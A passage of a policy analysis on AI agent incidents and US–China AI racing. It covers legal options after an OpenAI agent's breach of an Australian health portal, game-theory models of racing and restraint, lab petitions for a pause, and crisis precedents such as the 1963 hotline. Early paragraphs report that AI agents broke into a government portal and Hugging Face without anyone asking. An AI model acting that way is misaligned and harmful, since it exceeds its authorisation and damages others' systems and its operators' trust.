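ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government's taskforce considered whether anyone had committed an offence and whether the law suited AI agents. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained that an AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to show that the company had intent or knowledge, even though the agent did something that nobody at the company had asked for or perhaps foreseen.

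A civil case would avoid the question of criminal intent. If Australia followed Canada's method, it would claim only its extra costs. Information Age describes some of the work behind those costs, including overnight analysis, help from penetration testers and repairs to the portal. The evidence of the intrusion is good because OpenAI described it in its September email and offered to provide supporting evidence. But Australia's own systems missed the breach, so much of its case would depend on what the defendant chose to hand over.

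A due diligence claim against the United States would probably fail. The smelter tribunal required serious consequences, and the damage to the portal was small. By comparison, a 2022 breach at the insurer Medibank exposed the personal and health data of about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Nothing public suggests that Washington knew about OpenAI's agents in June. Australia could argue that Washington should have required developers to monitor their agents, but the Hugging Face hack that made the danger obvious came three weeks later. A similar breach in 2027 would support a stronger claim, because Washington could no longer call it a surprise.

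Australia could also argue, as Canada did, that trespass alone violates sovereignty. But Canada was complaining about the other government's own satellite, and the settlement did not resolve whether Canada was right. The United States would have to consent before a court or panel could hear either claim.

Any claim would also cause political friction. Sowetan's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) describes existing strains over Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its plans for user safety rules, which Washington has called censorship. Australia has leverage over OpenAI without going to a tribunal, because the company is a partner in large data centres that were awaiting government clearance when news of the breach broke.

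The Australian government has concentrated on changing its own law. It plans mandatory reporting and will consider reforming criminal law for serious misuse of AI, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. New offences would not normally apply to an earlier breach. Under a reimbursement clause like the one suggested above, Australia could have billed the United States for the repairs, and the United States could have passed the bill on to OpenAI, without anyone having to prove what the company knew.

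## Whether incident agreements can reduce racing

Settling a dispute addresses the damage from one incident, but not the haste that may have helped cause it. Companies and governments that fear falling behind have a reason to race, which means developing AI faster or less carefully than they would if they were sure rivals would hold back too. Racing leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Secretive developers are also poor sources of incident reports, so racing can weaken an incident agreement.

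### The race as a game

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or show restraint, with illustrative payoffs in arbitrary units. If both show restraint, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 9 and its rival gets 2. If both race, neither gains a lead and both spend more, so each gets 4. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 20, whoever causes it. Both governments believe the risk of disaster is zero if both show restraint, 5% if one races, and 8% if both race.

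A lone racer's expected payoff is then 9 − 0.05 × 20 = 8. The table shows a state's expected payoff from each choice, first with these beliefs and then after a serious incident has raised both governments' estimates of the risk to 20% and 25%.

| Believed risk (one racer, two racers) | Choice | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 8% | Restrain | 6 | 1 |
| 5%, 8% | Race | 8 | 2.4 |
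| 20%, 25% | Restrain | 6 | −2 |
| 20%, 25% | Race | 5 | −1 |

Before the incident, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2.4 each, although they would get 6 each if both showed restraint. After the incident, restraint is the best reply to restraint, because 6 is more than 5, but racing is still the best reply to racing, because losing 1 is better than losing 2. Each side now wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this a coordination game.

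In a coordination game, a state's choice between restraint and racing depends on the probability *q* it assigns to its rival showing restraint. The expected payoff is 6*q* − 2(1 − *q*) for restraint and 5*q* − (1 − *q*) for racing, so restraint is the better choice when the state thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to restrain.

A small scare would not be enough to reduce racing. A state that races alone gains 3 over mutual restraint, and a disaster would lose it 20, so restraint makes sense only if the state believes that one racer creates more than a 15% (3/20) risk of disaster. Above that point, the higher the believed risk, the less the state needs to trust its rival. If it puts the risk at 16% with one racer and 21% with two, it has to be 83% confident that its rival will hold back. At 30% and 35%, it needs to be only 25% confident.

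An incident also has to frighten both governments before either will choose not to race. If Washington raised its estimate of the danger after an incident and Beijing did not, Beijing would still race whatever Washington did. Expecting this, Washington would do better to race as well.

### What an agreement can change

Notifying another country of an incident does not change any of the payoffs in an AI race. If Washington tells Beijing that American AI agents have broken into a Chinese power company, a lead in AI is still as valuable as it was before, and falling behind is still as harmful.

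But the message can change what Beijing believes about risk. Chinese officials learn about a kind of failure they might not have known of, and because Washington sent the message, each government knows that the other knows. This is more useful than a secret intelligence report, which would raise the fears of only one side. But Beijing could also conclude that American developers are careless and its own are not. If both sides handled the incident well, they might decide that the risk was smaller than they had thought. Because warnings can make governments either more or less worried, people drafting a channel should not count on them to produce restraint.

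Verification affects *q* because a state that can see its rival holding back has more reason to trust it. Verification also shortens the time a cheating state can race alone. Suppose the gains in the game build up evenly over a year, and a state starts racing the day it discovers cheating. With the original low risks, the cheating state earns at a rate of 8 until discovery and 2.4 afterwards. It does better than 6 only if it stays hidden for more than 64% of the year, or nearly eight months. If inspectors could reliably detect cheating within seven months, restraint would hold even without an incident to frighten the two sides.

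That result assumes that the honest side can catch up once it starts racing. If a few months' lead decided the race, seven months would be far too long. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers chips that could enforce an agreement, treats the first defector's gain as a key test of stability. Agreements that only verify can look weak by this test, since a state could break one suddenly and openly. An agreement is more stable if it lowers the risk of catastrophe, because a state that leaves it gives up more safety.

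### Ten years of racing models

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2016. In it, competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. The danger depends on how capable the teams are, how hostile they are to each other and what they know about each other. Teams that know too much about their rivals' progress may give up more safety, which is awkward for anyone who favours openness. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly, while unsafe ones go faster at their own risk.

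Later researchers asked when states would stop racing out of self-interest. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the think tank RAND, model two countries racing to build AI that can replace people in most economic and military work. Arriving first is worth *A* and arriving second *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x* of arriving first. Racing pays whatever the rival does as long as

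(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

where *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. If arriving first is worth 100, arriving second 40, and the slower country has a 30% chance, the left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12. Once both countries put the shared cost above 12, mutual restraint becomes stable. Abraham and colleagues stress that the two countries would still need ways to share information and verify each other's promises.

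In their version with repeated rounds, when the prize for arriving first still outweighs the risk, cooperation is easier if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and the breakthrough looks distant. Announcements that the breakthrough is near may therefore make governments both more afraid and less willing to wait.

Much of the disagreement is about how bad a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, calculates that a 10% risk is enough to make a mutual pause stable if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. In the game above, if disaster meant a loss of 200 instead of 20, the threshold would fall from 15% to 1.5%. Anthropic's Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so on that view the leading companies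 are already in a coordination game. A commenter replied that winning might be as good as disaster is bad, especially for a leader who hoped that advanced AI would prevent their own ageing and death.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing are reasons not to race. Americans who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If so, a rival about to lose the race might start a war, and the winner might lose control of the superintelligence it had built. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and its rival face a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

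### Leaders and laggards

Those models mostly treat the two sides as equals, which the United States and China are not. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one state to be ahead. Each state can pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. They find four possible situations. Both states may prefer to pause, both may race, each may want to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it.

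The table applies the formulas to a few cases and shows how bad a loss of control has to look, in multiples of the value of winning safely, before a state prefers to pause. The uncertainty is whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

| Case | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
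| The same as the first row, with a winner's advantage of 70% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| A slightly stronger state, otherwise as in the first row | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Its slightly weaker rival | 2.8 | 13.4 |

When the level of fear falls between the two figures in a row, a state will pause only if it trusts its rival to do the same. When one state is ahead, a joint pause requires a level of fear at which the weaker state would agree to it. Here a small gap raises that level from 1.6 to 2.8, because the weaker state has more to gain from racing while the leader pauses. Some American officials worry that China would use a pause to catch up, and the formulas also predict this risk.

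Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, citing expert statements, polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence for their hope that a moratorium is getting closer, because governments can fund an institute without changing their minds about racing, and the evidence doesn't show what officials in Beijing and Washington would give up.

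Their model also has only two players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build general AI. Few could train a frontier model, but if enough could, the least cautious might decide the outcome for everyone.

### Trust and being watched

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh come closest to describing a pause after an incident, because they let rivals watch and respond to each other over time. *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) studies two firms that can stop developing but cannot start again. Each suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms almost always stop. In between, either outcome is possible.

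Faster monitoring reduces racing only above a certain speed. When trust is moderate, a modest improvement in speed can make racing worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting to see the other stop first. Slow inspections of a joint pause could have the same effect on two governments. Fixing the start of the pause in the agreement would reduce the temptation to wait, since neither government could then claim to be waiting its turn.

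*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models firms that can speed up, slow down and restart development. The danger depends on how far the most advanced model is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, firms race. When it is high, the leader slows down to let safety research catch up, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. In the middle range, either pattern can last. Firms find it harder to hold back if their rivals can hide new models inside the laboratory for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts.

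These results seem to conflict with the 2016 finding that information about rivals can be dangerous. They differ because each team in the older model chooses only once, so a team that learns it is slightly behind can only cut corners. When the game continues, a state can also reward its rival's restraint by matching it. An incident agreement between two governments that meet every few months looks more like the continuing game. Still, it would be sensible to leave a model's capabilities out of routine warnings, because a warning that also reveals a lead may provoke the other side to hurry.

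People may not behave as either kind of model assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward but built up a private risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. These choices came partly from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not only from appetite for risk. The participants were not heads of government, and their unsafe choices put only themselves at risk. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on fear of disaster, since a government that fears both AI and its rival may still speed up.

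### The petition and Anthropic's conditions

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents had finished hacking Hugging Face, employees of the leading American developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures soon afterwards, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

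The petition's signatories called for the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they accepted that no laboratory could reasonably stop alone. OpenAI helped shape the wording, and Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Company leaders had said similar things before. At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would back a pause if every competitor joined, and answered "I think so".

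Those are the answers one would expect in a coordination game, but a company that meant to race could give them too, knowing that its condition would never be met.

Anthropic had set out its conditions on 4 June, in a report on AI systems that improve themselves. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), quotes the main ones. Several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic admitted that this is harder than nuclear arms control because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, whoever carries on in secret could inherit the lead, and earlier verification systems took decades to build.

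Goldstein supports the attempt but thinks Anthropic understated the obstacles. Any pause would have to cover the companies that design and make AI chips. The report also never mentions China, whose participation is essential. Goldstein thinks Beijing is interested in safeguards largely because it wants to reduce the American lead.

By September, the incidents had changed some minds. In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense, but on 12 September he published an essay calling for a slowdown when safeguards cannot keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he cited the Hugging Face hack and early evidence of AI that improves itself as two warning signs. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with him within days. According to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on making AI safer could cut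 the risk substantially.

This is the best evidence so far that an incident can make rivals believe the risk is higher, as the game requires. But it happened among American companies because the hack became public, without any government notification. Amodei's critics, including the investor and Trump adviser David Sacks, questioned his motives, and others have warned that a government-backed slowdown would mostly protect the leading companies.

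IFP, a Washington innovation policy think tank, found the petition's word "pacing" too vague to act on and proposed a conditional version. Officials would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. This resembles an incident agreement in having a trigger and a prepared response, but the trigger is a capability rather than an incident.

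### What each capital fears

The US government mainly fears losing its lead in AI. Anthropic shares that fear, even though it has called for a pause. In a policy paper about the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. That position is compatible with a pause only if the pause can keep the gap between the two countries roughly as it is, which means China would be agreeing to stay behind.

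Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai read the June proposal that way in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They point out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the proposal, and that a pause would make it harder for new competitors to enter. They warn that such calls could become a rhetorical tool in the competition between states, and say that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities. They also note that Anthropic's models serve American security agencies, which a company-led pause would not bind.

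Eight days after Anthropic's report, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all customers. This would look to a Chinese official like proof that Washington controls access to AI for its own advantage, whatever security reasons it gave.

The two fears lead to different objections to verification. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training methods, while the United States, home to most of the largest AI companies, sees no reason to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them itself. A simple incident channel avoids both objections because it does not require either side to stop work or open its laboratories. This makes it easy to accept, but also means it does little to change the payoffs from racing.

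### A first step, a substitute or neither

Supporters of limits on AI can see an incident agreement as a first step. It would give the two governments shared definitions, a list of people to call, engineers who have worked together and a record of what went wrong. After a serious accident, officials could extend something that already worked. The 2008 financial crisis showed that governments respond better when capable institutions already exist. IFP similarly recommends that Washington use the dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures.

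This argument has only modest historical support. The phone line set up between American and Chinese leaders in 1998 has not led to any agreement limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons. A communication channel leads to further agreements only if someone has planned the next step. It would help to write that step into the incident agreement, for example by requiring the two governments to review after a year whether any type of incident had become common enough to justify a limit.

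An incident agreement could also become a substitute for limits by reducing the pressure for them. Leaders who have a hotline may feel that they have dealt with the problem. IFP argues that modest preparation now could prevent harsher measures later, such as a broad ban on new data centres. IFP sees this as an advantage, but it would be a danger to anyone who thinks harsh measures are necessary.

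The game shows how the substitution could work even if everyone is sincere. After the incident, with risks of 20% and 25%, restraint is the best reply to restraint. But if good warning and response arrangements reduce the loss from a disaster from 20 to 14, a lone racer's expected payoff is 9 − 0.2 × 14 = 6.2, which is more than the 6 from mutual restraint. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. In this example, any arrangement that reduces the loss from a disaster by more than a quarter has this effect.

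This argument does not justify keeping disasters damaging. If the two sides would race anyway, incident agreements raise each side's expected payoff from −1 to 0.5. They do harm only if the sides would otherwise have restrained themselves, which at present looks unlikely. A hotline also helps most with limited accidents such as break-ins, and very little with a permanent loss of control, the disaster that gives states the strongest reason to hold back. The political version of the argument is more worrying than the mathematical one, because politicians have limited attention and may spend it on a hotline, which brings good publicity.

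A more modest view is that incident agreements prevent misunderstandings but have no effect on the race. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the Shenzhen summit would not change America's choice to compete strategically with China, and the same could be true of the incident channel. The channel would still be worth having. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, which would do 10 units of harm to each side, and the channel lowers that chance to 1%. Each side gains 0.4 units on average whether it races or holds back, so its choice stays the same. If racing makes accidents more frequent, the channel helps racers slightly more.

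On present evidence, the modest view best describes the September channel, because the channel contains no duty to report and nothing to verify. The first-step view describes what a better agreement could become. To affect the race, such an agreement would have to inform both governments of the same dangers and include verification good enough to convince each that the other had held back.

### What crises have produced

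Many people expect a serious accident to reduce racing where argument has not. Choussat and Khoja think the political will for a joint slowdown could appear quickly if AI caused mass unemployment or helped terrorists, since both countries would suffer. Wilkinson and colleagues more cautiously say that crises often produce rules but do not reliably produce good ones, and the usual precedents support this view.

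| Crisis | What followed within a year | What took much longer or never came |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | The Moscow–Washington hotline in June 1963, and a partial ban on nuclear tests in August | Limits on the number of missiles, in 1972 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and on assistance, in September 1986 | A convention on the safety of power reactors, in 1994, which relies on peer review |
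| WannaCry ransomware, May 2017 | Stronger national cyber authorities and clearer norms for states | A treaty limiting states' hacking tools |
| AI agents' break-ins, mid-2026 | A US–China dialogue and a promised incident channel, in September 2026 | Any duty to notify, or any written limit on AI development |

After the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl, countries agreed on communication first, in 1963 and 1986, and on limits later, if at all. Neither crisis stopped the activity that had caused it. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew several times over in the decade after the missile crisis, and countries kept building reactors after Chernobyl. Americans and Russians began inspections to count each other's warheads a quarter of a century after the missile crisis.

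In both cases, a frightening event made governments ready to sign, but others had already done much of the drafting. Diplomats had been working on a test ban since 1958. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl, which helps explain how states agreed on a convention so quickly.

The leaders of 1962 were also far more frightened than anyone seems to be now. Finke cites President Kennedy's estimate that the missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, and connects such beliefs with states' later willingness to accept international nuclear inspections. Kennedy's estimate is well above the 15% risk at which the illustrative game changes. Khrushchev had seen the same danger, so both leaders changed their minds together.

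The incidents of 2026 had little of this force. No one died, the known damage was small, and most of the agents were American, so Beijing could treat them as an American problem. The break-ins frightened AI developers much more than they frightened policymakers.

The US-China rivalry had changed little by November 2026. Days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI technology. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats in the new Congress to press for even stricter controls from January.

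Supporters of the controls in Washington would argue that they give the United States more time to manage the risks. IFP recommends combining tighter controls with joint guidelines because it thinks a longer lead provides both time and leverage. A country far enough ahead could slow down without losing its lead. But this helps only if the country does slow down, and the US administration has not publicly offered to trade any of its lead for a slowdown. A wider gap also gives China more reason to keep racing through any pause, as the figures for the weaker state in Roussel and colleagues' model suggest. The controls may therefore make it safer for the United States to slow down alone but harder for the two countries to agree to slow down together.

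Export controls on chips complicate the sharing of incident warnings. If a Chinese official receives a warning about a dangerous new model a week after China loses access to the chips needed to build one, the official has some reason to suspect that the warning is meant to slow China down. Verification could reduce that suspicion, but the parties would have to agree on it first.

The 1963 nuclear test ban suggests how far a limit on AI might go if a worse accident made both governments willing to accept one. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests stayed legal, largely because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections, and both countries carried out hundreds more.
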